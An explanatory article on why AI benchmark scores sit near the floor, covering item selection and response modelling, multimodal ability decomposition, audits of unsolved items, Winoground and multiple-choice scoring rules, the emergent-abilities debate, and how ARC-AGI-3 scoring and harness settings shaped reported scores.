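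Most of the increase comes from selecting items, and very little from cleaning them. Part of the selection effect is automatic, because the procedure chose items that had already separated these same models in the expected order. A fairer test would select items using some models and measure the spread among others.

### Why item response models need many test-takers

An item response model places items and models on the same scale, so unlike a correlation, it shows how far a hard item lies beyond the best model. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive domains, fitted an item response model to results from 47 model configurations on 820 items. The strongest configuration had an estimated ability of about 1.63, and many items had difficulties above that. Estimated ability had a correlation of about 0.99 with plain average score, so the ranking barely changed and the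 benefit was the information about the items.

Estimating a question's difficulty requires results from many models, because the only direct evidence is which models answered it correctly. If one model in 12 solves a question, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate among similar models runs from 1.5% to 35%. That range spans about 3.6 units of difficulty, which is more than the gap between a weak and a strong model in many groups. If 83 models in 1,000 solve it, the range shrinks to about 0.45 units. If no model solves it, the results give only a lower limit on its difficulty, and any exact figure comes from the assumptions of the fitting method.

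In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) used the answers of 1,000 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. They also split the models into random halves and fitted each half separately, and the two sets of difficulty estimates had a correlation of 0.992. The sample is less varied than its size suggests, since it contains 869 distinct models and only 50 combinations of model family and size.

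Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted four parameters to each of 41,871 items using only 12 models, which gives three marks per item parameter, compared with 500 in Paquin and Jain's study. They used neural networks to make the estimates more stable, and found that parameters fitted to random subsets of the items correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 with those fitted to the full set. But the same 12 models answered every subset, so this check does not show whether 12 other models would produce similar difficulties.

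Joshi and colleagues chose the point-biserial correlation because they judged that a stable item response model typically needs results from hundreds of varied models, which few vision-language benchmarks have. Histograms, pair counts and cautious use of correlations are more realistic for someone with results from 10 to 30 models.

### Separating image, text and combined ability

A model can fail a multimodal item because it misreads the image, misunderstands the question or cannot combine the two. The usual table of right and wrong answers does not distinguish these causes. In *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models each item in four forms: with both image and text, with only the image, with only the text, and with neither, leaving just the instructions and answer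 options.

Their method, M3IRT, divides ability and difficulty into parts. In its simpler single-scale version, the sums are

ability = base + image + text + combined

difficulty = base − image − text − combined

The difficulty formula subtracts the image and text terms only when the model receives the matching input, and the combined term only when it receives both. It subtracts them because each input makes the item easier. A large combined term means the item becomes much easier only when the model has both the image and the text.

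For example, two items might each have a base difficulty of 3, and a model might have an ability of 0 in every format, with discrimination set to 1. The first item has an image term of 0.5, a text term of 0.5 and a combined term of 2. The second has only a text term, of 3. With both inputs, these terms lower each item's difficulty to 0, and the model succeeds half the time. With the text alone, its success rate falls to about 8% on the first item, which needs both inputs, but stays at 50% on the second, which it can solve without the image.

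Uebayashi and colleagues tested 24 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMMU (university-level questions), MathVista (visual mathematics) and SEED-Bench (general image understanding). The best model on MMMU had a high combined image-and-text ability, while the models in second and third place depended mainly on text. The researchers also made faulty items by swapping images or text between questions, and added enough of them to make up half of each benchmark. When they used the new methods to select half of the enlarged MMMU set, only 24% of the selected items were faulty. With 3% of the items, the single-scale version produced a model ranking that had a rank correlation of 0.9 with the original benchmark's.

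The estimated parts describe how models answer, and people may answer differently. Nine crowd workers answered 200 questions from each benchmark with the image, the text or both. The combined term correlated with the workers' gain from having both inputs at 0.35 on SEED-Bench, 0.08 on MMMU and −0.16 on MathVista. The workers did poorly on MMMU and MathVista, so those two comparisons are weak evidence either way.

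M3IRT is of limited use for the very hardest items. If every model fails an item in all four forms, the marks don't show what the models lack.

An easier check is to run the benchmark again without the images. Joshi and colleagues did this with all 27 models, and average scores fell by 60.2 points on counting tasks, 14.9 on spatial reasoning and 13.0 on mathematics. They took the smaller drops on spatial reasoning and mathematics as a sign that models rely on text for those tasks. For spatial reasoning, a floor effect is a better explanation. The best model scored only 36.8% on the spatial items and many scored around 20% or less, so a drop of 14.9 points removes most of a typical score.

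Joshi and colleagues then discarded items that models could solve without the image, including 72.07% of the 220,413 general items. For most datasets with open answers, they discarded an item if even one of the 27 models answered it correctly. If each model has an independent 5% chance of guessing an answer, at least one of the 27 will guess it 75% of the time. The rule is likely to remove many items that require the image but have common answers, such as a colour or a small number.

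### Different strengths behind similar low totals

Grouping items by skill is another way to find differences that a low total score hides. *CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 3,443 items that require learning from supplied material such as maps, scientific papers and financial reports. The items are divided into three groups, which test finding evidence, applying new information and learning new knowledge. Five of the six models' total scores are within 1.4 points of each other.

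| Model | Total | Finding evidence | Applying information | Learning knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 28.5 | 30.8 | 13.1 | 35.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 19.9 | 17.6 | 25.8 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.6 | 18.7 | 28.8 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 28.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 18.6 | 15.1 | 29.5 | 19.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 18.5 | 18.0 | 22.4 | 16.6 |

The total scores of Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.4 differ by one point, which is about one standard error if the samples are treated as independent. On the 677 items about learning new knowledge, the scores differ by 15 points, or about eight standard errors, which is a real difference in ability that can't be seen in the totals.

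InternVL3.5 has the only clear lead in the table, and that lead depends heavily on the mix of items. MIRBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about several images at once, makes up 1,063 of the 3,443 items. InternVL3.5 scored 48.1% on it and Kimi-K2.6 scored 9.9%. Without MIRBench, InternVL3.5's total would be about 20%, below Kimi-K2.6's total of about 24%.

Individual datasets also contain floors that the totals do not show. On 96 items that require learning rules from tables, four of the six models scored zero. InternVL3.5 also scored zero on 206 financial-report items, but Wei and colleagues report that the inputs exceeded the maximum length it accepts, so that score does not measure its financial reasoning. Scores on small datasets need more caution because they are less precise. For example, a score of 20% on a dataset with only 43 items has a standard error of about 6 points.

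### Auditing the items nobody solves

Someone has to inspect each item that no model solves, because histograms and correlations cannot show whether it is faulty or just very hard. A short calculation can estimate how many faults to expect.

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's items are faulty and no model ever solves them, while the models also fail 10% of the sound items. Of 1,000 items, 50 are faulty and 950 are sound, and the models all fail 95 of the sound ones. That makes 145 unsolved items, of which 50, or 34%, are faulty. In general,

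share of unsolved items that are faulty = f / (f + (1 − f) × u)

where f is the share of all items that are faulty and u is the share of sound items that no model solves. With f fixed at 5%, the result depends heavily on how hard the benchmark is.

| Sound items that no model solves | Unsolved items per 1,000 | Share of them that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 905 | 6% |
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 10% | 145 | 34% |
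| 2% | 69 | 72% |

On a benchmark near its floor, an unsolved item is hardly more likely to be faulty than any other, so an auditor must read many items to find each fault. As models improve, they solve more of the sound items, and faulty items make up a larger share of those left unsolved. An auditor can then find each fault by reading fewer items, so a benchmark's builder should repeat the audit whenever stronger models appear.

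An audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from Python projects, produced figures close to those in the example. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the same rate holds for all 85, about 30 tasks, or 6% of the benchmark, are invalid. With only 40 tasks inspected, the 95% interval for the 6% figure runs from about 4% to 9%. Brand and Denain also judged the tasks strictly to get an upper estimate.

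Auditors can also examine items that models answer correctly only some of the time. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. If several strong models independently give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the key is worth checking. For a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, OpenAI built a pipeline that reviewed the tasks, the models' attempts and the records of how they failed.

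Joshi and colleagues automated the inspection. They first flagged every item that all 27 models failed. They then had a stronger model, GPT-5.2, examine each flagged item with its official answer, and discarded those it judged ambiguous, wrongly labelled or too low in resolution. Their published discard rates are shares of all items, including those that models solved.

| Group | All items | Unsolved by all 27 models | Discarded | Share of all items | Share of unsolved items |
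|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | 8,462 | 4,153 | 3,560 | 42.07% | 86% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 855 | 420 | 24.3% | 49% |
| All nine skill groups | 460,325 | 19,048 | 13,981 | 3.04% | 73% |

MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU and belongs to the general group. The high spatial rate comes almost entirely from two sets of driving and surveillance images. Joshi and colleagues attribute it mainly to low resolution, but in their counts the judge cited ambiguity most often, for 3,285 spatial items, compared with 2,639 for wrong answers and 1,775 for resolution. (One item can have several faults.) This matters for repairing the items, since a sharper image will not fix an ambiguous question.

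Some of the discarded items were probably sound. The judge was instructed to mark an item as invalid when in doubt, and Joshi and colleagues accepted the loss of some valid hard items because they had plenty of others. A judge that misreads a difficult image will mark the correct key as wrong, so its mistakes are likely to fall on the hardest sound items. Those are the items a benchmark most needs to measure stronger models later.

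The share of the judge's rejections that are wrong depends on the mix of items it receives. Suppose it catches 90% of faulty items and wrongly rejects 20% of sound ones. In the example with 50 faulty and 95 sound unsolved items, it rejects 45 faulty items and 19 sound ones, so 30% of its rejections are wrong. If the models instead fail half of the sound items, the judge receives 475 of them and rejects 95, so 68% of its rejections are wrong. On a benchmark near its floor, an expert should therefore review the judge's rejections before anyone deletes the items.

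Discarding unsolved items also makes a benchmark look easier without adding any information about the models. Without them, MMMU-Pro shrinks from 1,730 items to 1,310, so a model with 519 correct answers rises from 30% to about 40%. All scores and the gaps between them grow by the same factor, while the models' order and the number of items on which any two models differ stay the same.

Selecting items by correlation would then also remove the remaining unsolved items, because they don't distinguish between any of the current models. To leave room for stronger models, Joshi and colleagues reserve up to 20% of each DatBench subset for items that all 27 models failed but the judge accepted as correct and unambiguous. When these items make up the full 20%, none of the 27 models can score above 80% and the gaps between their scores shrink by a fifth, but the benchmark can measure progress beyond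 the best of them.

The quality of the reserve depends on the judge and the models used to build it. In the example above, the judge accepts 76 sound items and 5 faulty ones, so about 6% of the reserve could never measure progress. The 27 models were also small, and Joshi and colleagues limited each model's answers to 4,096 tokens (word fragments). Larger models may already solve many of the reserved items, and testing one on the reserve would show how much room for improvement is left.

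## Checking whether the scoring rule creates the floor

A benchmark with sound items can still produce scores near the floor because of its scoring rule. Requiring several correct judgments at once lowers scores, and letting a model pick from a short list raises them. Anyone who has kept the raw outputs can often check for these effects by rescoring the outputs under a second rule, without running the models again.

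### How Winoground marks an item

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, published 400 items that each contain two images and two captions. The two captions use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". A model rates how well each of the four image–caption combinations matches, and three scores follow from those ratings:

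- The text score counts an item if each image has a higher rating with its own caption than with the other caption.
- The image score counts an item if each caption has a higher rating with its own image than with the other image.
- The group score counts an item only if it passes both of these tests.

If a model assigns the four ratings at random, its chance of passing the text score is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, because that score depends on two comparisons with no ratings in common. The same reasoning gives 1/4 for the image score. The group score depends on all four comparisons, which share ratings, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. An item passes only if the two correct combinations have the two highest ratings. Four ratings form six possible pairs, each equally likely to be the highest two, so chance level is 1/6, or 16.7%.

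### Scores below chance

In 2022, Thrush and colleagues tested 19 model configurations. All 19 had group and image scores below chance, and only nine had text scores above chance. Their group scores ranged from 1.5% to 14.5%, while crowd workers, who judged one image and one caption at a time, had a group score of 85.5%.

Scores this low are odd, because a model guessing at random should average 16.7%. On 400 items, the standard error of a guesser's score is 1.9 points, so a score of 10% is more than three standard errors below that average. Chance is unlikely to explain such low scores, especially across 19 configurations.

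A preference for one image explains it better. If a model rates one of the two images higher with both captions, it fails the image test for that item, and therefore the group test. Twelve of the 19 configurations had a group score of zero on items whose two images came from the same photo series. Thrush and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were choosing the same image or the same caption every time. The figure of 1/6 applies only to a guesser whose four ratings are independent, and a model with a strong preference for one image in every item would score zero.

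### Whether the items were to blame

In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) sorted the items by the abilities they require. They found 38 items that depend on a small, blurred or hidden detail, 56 with unusual images and 50 with unusual captions. Other items need outside knowledge, such as the fact that lizards are cold-blooded. In others, a caption fits both images, so even a perfect judge who saw one image-caption pair at a time could fail. The remaining 171 items had none of these complications.

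CLIP, a widely used model for matching images with text, had image and group scores of zero on the 38 items with hard-to-see details. It beat chance on all three scores only on items that need no understanding of word order, such as those with compounds like "banana split".

Removing the problem items does not remove the floor, however. In *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), CLIP's group score is 8.75% on all 400 items and 9.36% on the 171 uncomplicated ones. SigLIP 2-Giant, a much newer model, scores 13.25% and 15.20%, still below chance.

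Diwan and colleagues also gave three models an easier task with the same captions and images. For each caption, the model ranked all 800 images, and it succeeded if the correct image was among its top ten.

| Model | Group score | Right image in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 9.5% | 81.3% |
| UNITER | 7.25% | 55.3% |
| LXMERT | 2.75% | 26.5% |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 1.25% |

CLIP and UNITER are about one standard error apart on the strict group score but 26 points apart on the ranking task. The group score therefore hid a large difference between them, though the ranking task measures a broader skill. A model can put the right image in its top ten without being able to tell the two images in an item apart.

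To test whether the shared wording was the obstacle, Diwan and colleagues added paraphrases of each caption, which raised group scores by one point at most. They concluded, based on results under the original scoring rule, that the models' main weakness was probably in connecting differences between captions to differences between images.

### Scoring the best overall matching

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, kept the ratings and changed the rule. Two images and two captions allow only two complete pairings, the correct one and the swapped one. Their rule adds up the ratings in each pairing and passes the item if the correct pairing has the higher total. A made-up item shows the difference:

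| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Image B | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Each image has a higher rating with its own caption than with the other caption, so the item passes the text test. But caption B has a higher rating with image A (0.29) than with its own image (0.25), so the item fails the image and group tests. It passes under the matching rule because the correct pairing totals 0.56, which is more than the swapped pairing's 0.53.

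On Winoground, changing the scoring rule raised the score of SigLIP-B16, a small image–text model, from 10.25% to 67%. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model, rose from 69.75% to 91.38%.

Zhu and colleagues point out that a pass under the new rule can become a pass under the old one if the researcher trains the model on the pairings it has just chosen, without using the answer key, until its ratings satisfy all four of the original comparisons. They therefore compare the new figures directly with earlier group scores. But this training uses the test items, so the unmodified model would not score 67% under the original rule.

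### Correcting for chance

The new rule is also easier to pass by guessing. With only two possible pairings, a random guesser is right half the time. (With three images and three captions per item, guessing would earn 1/60 under the old rule and 1/6 under the new one.) Scores with different chance levels need a common scale, and the usual correction is

corrected score = (score − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

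A guesser gets 0% on this scale and a perfect model gets 100%.

| Model | Group score | Corrected | Matching score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25% | −11% | 60% | 20% |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25% | −8% | 67% | 34% |
| SigLIP-L16 | 13% | −4% | 69.5% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 64% | 91.38% | 83% |

SigLIP-B16 gains 57 points before correction and 42 after. The remaining gain is evidence of ability, since its score of 67% is almost seven standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. The ratings therefore contain information about the correct pairing that the group score did not capture.

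The new matching rule does not separate the weaker models any better than the old rule. If the scores are treated as independent samples, CLIP-B16 and SigLIP-L16 are 2.7 standard errors apart under the old rule and 2.8 under the new one. The gap between SigLIP-L16 and GPT-4.1 shrinks from 20 standard errors to about 8. The new rule is useful for finding out whether a low-scoring model has any of the ability being tested, but it adds little to the ranking.

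Zhu and colleagues also describe GPT-4.1's 91.38% as the first result above human performance on Winoground. The human score of 85.5% comes from the old group test. The new matching test could only raise it, because any item that passes the group test also passes the matching test. For one item, all ten workers accepted the caption "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both images but paired the other caption correctly, so the item fails the group test but passes the matching test. Until someone rescores the workers' answers with the matching test, the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4.1 outperformed them.

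### What the one-to-one rule adds

Unlike the original rule, the matching rule uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one image. A model can therefore pass an item despite preferring the wrong caption for one image, as long as it prefers the correct caption for the other image more strongly. If the rating of image B with caption A in the made-up item rose from 0.24 to 0.26, the model would prefer the wrong caption for image B, but the correct pairing would still have the higher total, 0.56 to 0.55.

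*Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) provides a way to measure how much this matters. The method removes the part of the model's internal representation of each image that points towards the average of the two captions. This cancels any tendency for one image to score higher regardless of caption, and the paper proves that it never changes which caption scores higher for a given image. After the change, an item passes the group test whenever it passes the text test. The method uses both captions but handles each image separately, so it doesn't use the one-to-one rule.

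They applied it to SigLIP-base, whose original group score is also 10.25%.

| Rule | Items passed, of 400 | Score | Chance level | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original group score | 41 | 10.25% | 16.7% | −7.7% |
| Preference for one image removed | 132 | 33% | 25% | 10.7% |
| Best overall matching | 269 | 67.25% | 50% | 34.5% |

The matching rule adds 228 passes to the original 41. Of these, 91 come from removing the bias toward one image. In the other 137, at least one image scores higher with the wrong caption, and the item passes only because the rule scores both images together.

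Some of those 137 passes probably still reflect knowledge. A model may give one caption higher scores in general, for example because of its wording, and the wrong caption then tends to score higher for one of the images. The matching rule also cancels this bias, because a bonus for one caption adds the same amount to both totals. Other passes are luck, which the correction for chance accounts for on average.

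The objection therefore affects the size of the result more than its direction. Without the one-to-one rule, SigLIP-base scores 33%, which is 3.7 standard errors above chance, so it has some ability on these items. Its corrected score is 11% or 34%, depending on whether each image must score highest with its own caption.

To see whether their approach works on data without groups, Zhu and colleagues also matched all 800 images to all 800 captions at once. The matching was still one-to-one, so this test does not show how much that rule contributes to the score. SigLIP-B16 paired 44.38% of the images correctly, compared with about 0.1% for random matching. This is weak evidence of sensitivity to word order, because a model that always found the right two captions and then chose between them at random would score 50%. The same test on ColorSwap, a benchmark of 300 similar items whose captions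 swap colours, gave 88%, which is too high to be explained by random choice between the two captions.

The right rule depends on how people will use the model. A search engine finding the best image for one caption has no second caption to consult, so a preference for certain images would cause real errors, and the image score counts them. The matching rule better suits a researcher who wants to know whether the model's ratings contain the relevant information at all.

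The original rule can also measure progress once models are good enough. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which generates text and uses more detailed image features than CLIP's single summary of each image, had a group score of 30% in Anudeep and Poddar's tests. GPT-4.1's 69.75% is well above the floor.

### How multiple choice lifts weak models

Multiple-choice scoring has the opposite effect and raises scores. In *DatBench: Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, Joshi and colleagues tested 27 vision-language models on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. When they removed the answer options, asked the models to write their own answers, and used a language model to judge whether each answer meant the same as the official one, average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%.

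Guessing explains only a small part of that 37-point drop. If every question has four options, correcting 77.56% for chance gives 70%, which leaves about 30 points to explain. Options also help a model by letting it eliminate implausible answers or recognise a correct answer that it couldn't have produced. Part of the drop may come from the new format, because a question without options can have several reasonable answers, and the judge may reject some of them.

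Joshi and colleagues found that weaker models lost the most points when the answer options were removed, and that the two formats agreed more closely for models above 80% on multiple choice. But the strongest model on multiple choice still lost almost 35 points, close to the average loss, so a high multiple-choice score did not guarantee that a model could answer without options.

Some questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make no sense without answer options. Joshi and colleagues asked each of these questions once for every rotation of its options and gave credit only if the model was right every time. With four options and four rotations, a model that guesses at random each time passes 0.4% of items instead of 25%. A model that always picks the first option passes none, because the correct answer comes first in only one rotation.

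Models that scored 20% to 30% on the ordinary format scored close to zero with rotated options. Joshi and colleagues call the ordinary score a "false floor" because it hides the point at which a model first acquires some of the skill. They also observe that rotated scores rise faster than ordinary ones from model to model. Arithmetic largely explains this. If guessing were the only difference between the formats, ordinary scores from 25% to 100% would correspond to rotated scores from about 0% to 100%, a slope of 4/3. The correction for chance stretches the scale by the same factor.

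Rotation has an advantage over the correction because it removes lucky answers from individual items, while the correction only subtracts the average number of them from the total score. Suppose one model knows the answers to 10 of 100 four-option questions, another knows 20, and both guess the rest.

| | Ordinary format | Rotated options |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, weaker model | 32.5% | 10.4% |
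| Expected score, stronger model | 40% | 20.3% |
| Gap | 7.5 points | 10 points |
| Standard deviation of the gap from lucky guesses | 5.6 points | 0.8 points |

In the ordinary format, the weaker model would tie or beat the stronger one about one time in ten. With rotated options, that almost never happens, but each question must be run four times instead of once.

Rotation can also be too strict. A model with an independent 80% chance of being right on each of four arrangements passes only 41% of the items, since 0.8⁴ is about 0.41. Reporting the share of correct rotations next to the strict score shows how much of a low result comes from inconsistency.

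### All-or-nothing scoring of long tasks

The same multiplication has a much larger effect on long tasks, such as repairing a program or completing a series of steps on a website. Many benchmarks for such tasks give a mark only if the final result is correct. If a task has n steps, each must succeed, and the model has the same independent chance p of completing each one, then

chance of completing the task = pⁿ

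| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 60% |

On 20-step tasks, raising per-step accuracy from 70% to 80% adds about one point to the score, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 70 points. Developers could therefore make steady progress for a long time with almost no change in the score, and then see it climb steeply. A model with 80% per-step accuracy would still score zero on almost a third of benchmarks with 100 such tasks.

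In principle, an analyst can reverse the calculation. The twentieth root of 12% is 90%, so a score of 12% on 20-step tasks suggests a reliability of 90% per step. This works only if all the steps are equally hard and independent. A model with perfect reliability on half of the tasks and 80% per step on the other half also averages 90% per step, but it completes 51% of the tasks. A model that corrects its own mistakes will also do better than the formula predicts. If the score is zero, the calculation gives no useful estimate, and the analyst needs records of the individual steps, which also make it possible to award partial credit.

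### The dispute over emergent abilities

Scores that stay at the floor and then rise steeply have also led to a debate about whether language models gain some abilities suddenly. Jason Wei and colleagues began it with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, a definition quoted in *Emergence* (2025). In the paper's examples, scores stay at chance level up to a certain model size and then rise well above it. If abilities develop this way, tests of small models can't predict what larger ones will do.

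Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric could produce the jump. Many of the tests gave credit only for answers that matched the key exactly. On a five-digit answer, improving from 50% to 90% accuracy per digit raises the exact-match score from 3% to 59%. A measure that gives credit for each correct token, or that uses the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, changes gradually over the same range. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the view that accuracy jumps as models grow while the underlying probabilities change smoothly.

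A test can also hide gradual progress by applying a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a model with a continuous underlying score that a benchmark converts to pass or fail. The score may rise steadily with model size, but the reported result stays at zero until the score crosses the threshold.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports both an abrupt rise in scores and the accuracy of each reasoning step. Among the 19 models tested, those trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations scored near zero, and scores rose abruptly above that level. The researchers fitted a trend to the accuracy of each step, leaving out the five best models. The trend predicted the stronger models' accuracy on every step except the last. On one set of questions, the last step was a simple division, which weak models can normally do, so the researchers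 suggest that errors from earlier steps had accumulated. They did not test this by splitting the tasks into smaller steps, so it remains a plausible hypothesis.

Later work found jumps that a change of metric does not remove. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during its initial training. They found that some abilities appear only when the loss falls below a threshold, and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". They therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size, so that an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

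*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested the metric explanation in another way. The researchers trained models on addition several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting conditions of training. They then replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any single token of the correct answer. The results still fell into separate clusters, so exact-match scoring had not created the division. In a graph that shows one trained model at each size, a jump between two neighbouring sizes may therefore partly reflect which seeds happened to succeed.

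The two sides' findings are compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a metric can make gradual progress look sudden, and the later studies showed that some changes remain abrupt under a continuous metric. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reaches a similar position and also asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail metric but rises smoothly under a finer one. The answer depends partly on what one wants to predict. A developer can use a rising probability of the correct answer as a sign that success is approaching, but the rise doesn't help a user whose task still fails.

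The practical test for a floored benchmark is to rescore the same outputs with a continuous measure. If the new scores separate the models or rise with model size, the pass mark was hiding differences. If they stay flat, the models may really lack the skill, or the measure may be unsuitable. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends further checks, including reporting results for easy and hard items separately, varying the prompt, and running the benchmark without worked examples in the prompt.

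This kind of rescoring often requires a model's output probabilities, which developers of closed models do not always provide. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 because it was the newest GPT model available to them that supplied these probabilities, as GPT-5 did not when they wrote in September 2025.

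## Checking whether the test setup creates the floor

A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that supplies the model's inputs, memory and tools during a test and passes on its actions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same 55 puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on those games.

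### The games

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, describes 135 turn-based games. Each frame is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses a key, undoes the last move or selects a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, so players need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

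The designers aimed for levels that random play would win at most once in 10,000 attempts, but they accepted some lucky wins on tutorial levels. Random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts.

The games form three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize itself tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, so called because testing sends them to the developers' servers. It keeps the other 55 fully private for its annual competition. Outside teams usually report their own scores on the public set, and ARC Prize says on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* that it can't verify these scores except in extraordinary cases.

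Scores from different sets of games are not interchangeable. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, but in its current testing policy, ARC Prize describes them as harder than the semi-private games. With the official harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the report better than the policy.

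### The human baseline and the score

About ten members of the public tried each game once, without instructions. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it, and it is in this sense that humans can solve 100% of the benchmark. The counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 finished games in 342 attempts on the public set, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

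For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. (With four finishers, it is the third-lowest count.) ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the agent's actions with this number and squares the result:

level score = min(1.15, (human actions / agent actions)²)

An agent that finishes a level with twice the human's actions therefore earns 25% for it, and one that needs ten times as many earns 1%. An unfinished level earns nothing. (The formula in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives a maximum of 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which presents another harness for these games, gives the official scorer's formula in the form above.)

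The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent finished. The benchmark score is the average over all games. For a game with six levels, the formula gives these scores:

| Levels finished | Same actions as the human | Twice as many | Five times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
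| 3 of 6 | 28.6% | 7.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 of 6 | 71.4% | 17.9% | 2.9% |
| 6 of 6 | 100% | 25% | 4% |

An agent that finishes the whole game slowly can score less than one that plays the tutorial well and then gets stuck. An agent that uses 20% more actions than the human baseline still earns 69%, but agents that need three and five times the baseline earn 11% and 4%, and both look like failures. The forum user momom2 objects that the metric punishes any performance below the human baseline so heavily that it is close to a yes-or-no test. The objection is sound for these much slower agents, though it overstates the penalty near the baseline.

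ARC Prize squared the ratio to separate near-human play from inefficient play. Squaring makes the benchmark better at distinguishing between agents near human level but worse at distinguishing between weak ones.

### The floor at launch

The *ARC-AGI-3* report lists four semi-private scores at launch: 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok 4.20. If every game has six levels, finishing one tutorial level at human speed adds 0.087 points to the score over 55 games. The four scores would then equal about six, five, two and one tutorial levels. Each score came from a single run, so the order of these models means very little.

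A cost-saving rule lowered such scores further. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has taken five times as many actions as the human on a level. An agent that needed six times as many actions as the human to finish every tutorial would score 0.13% without the rule. With the rule, it would score zero and never get to try the later levels. The report calls the effect negligible because a slower finish would score less than 4% for that level anyway, but 0.13% is more than Grok 4.20's entire score.

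ARC Prize changed the scoring on 14 April 2026. Until then, the baseline was the second-best player and the score for each level was capped at 100%. ARC Prize described the resulting rise of about half a point as marginal, but it was as large as the best model's whole score. ARC Prize also republished fifteen games that day. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) points out that comparing scores from before and after that date therefore combines differences in the agent's quality, the games' content and the scoring rule.

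### What the July harness left out

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July was a record, but it puzzled OpenAI's researchers because the same model had solved an open problem in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness.

After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model still saw its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold at most 42 frames. People need about 50 actions to complete level 6 of the public game vc33, so a model playing at that pace would no longer have the start of the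 level in its history by the time it reached the end.

OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning from turn to turn and used compaction, which summarises old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one sixth as many output tokens. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

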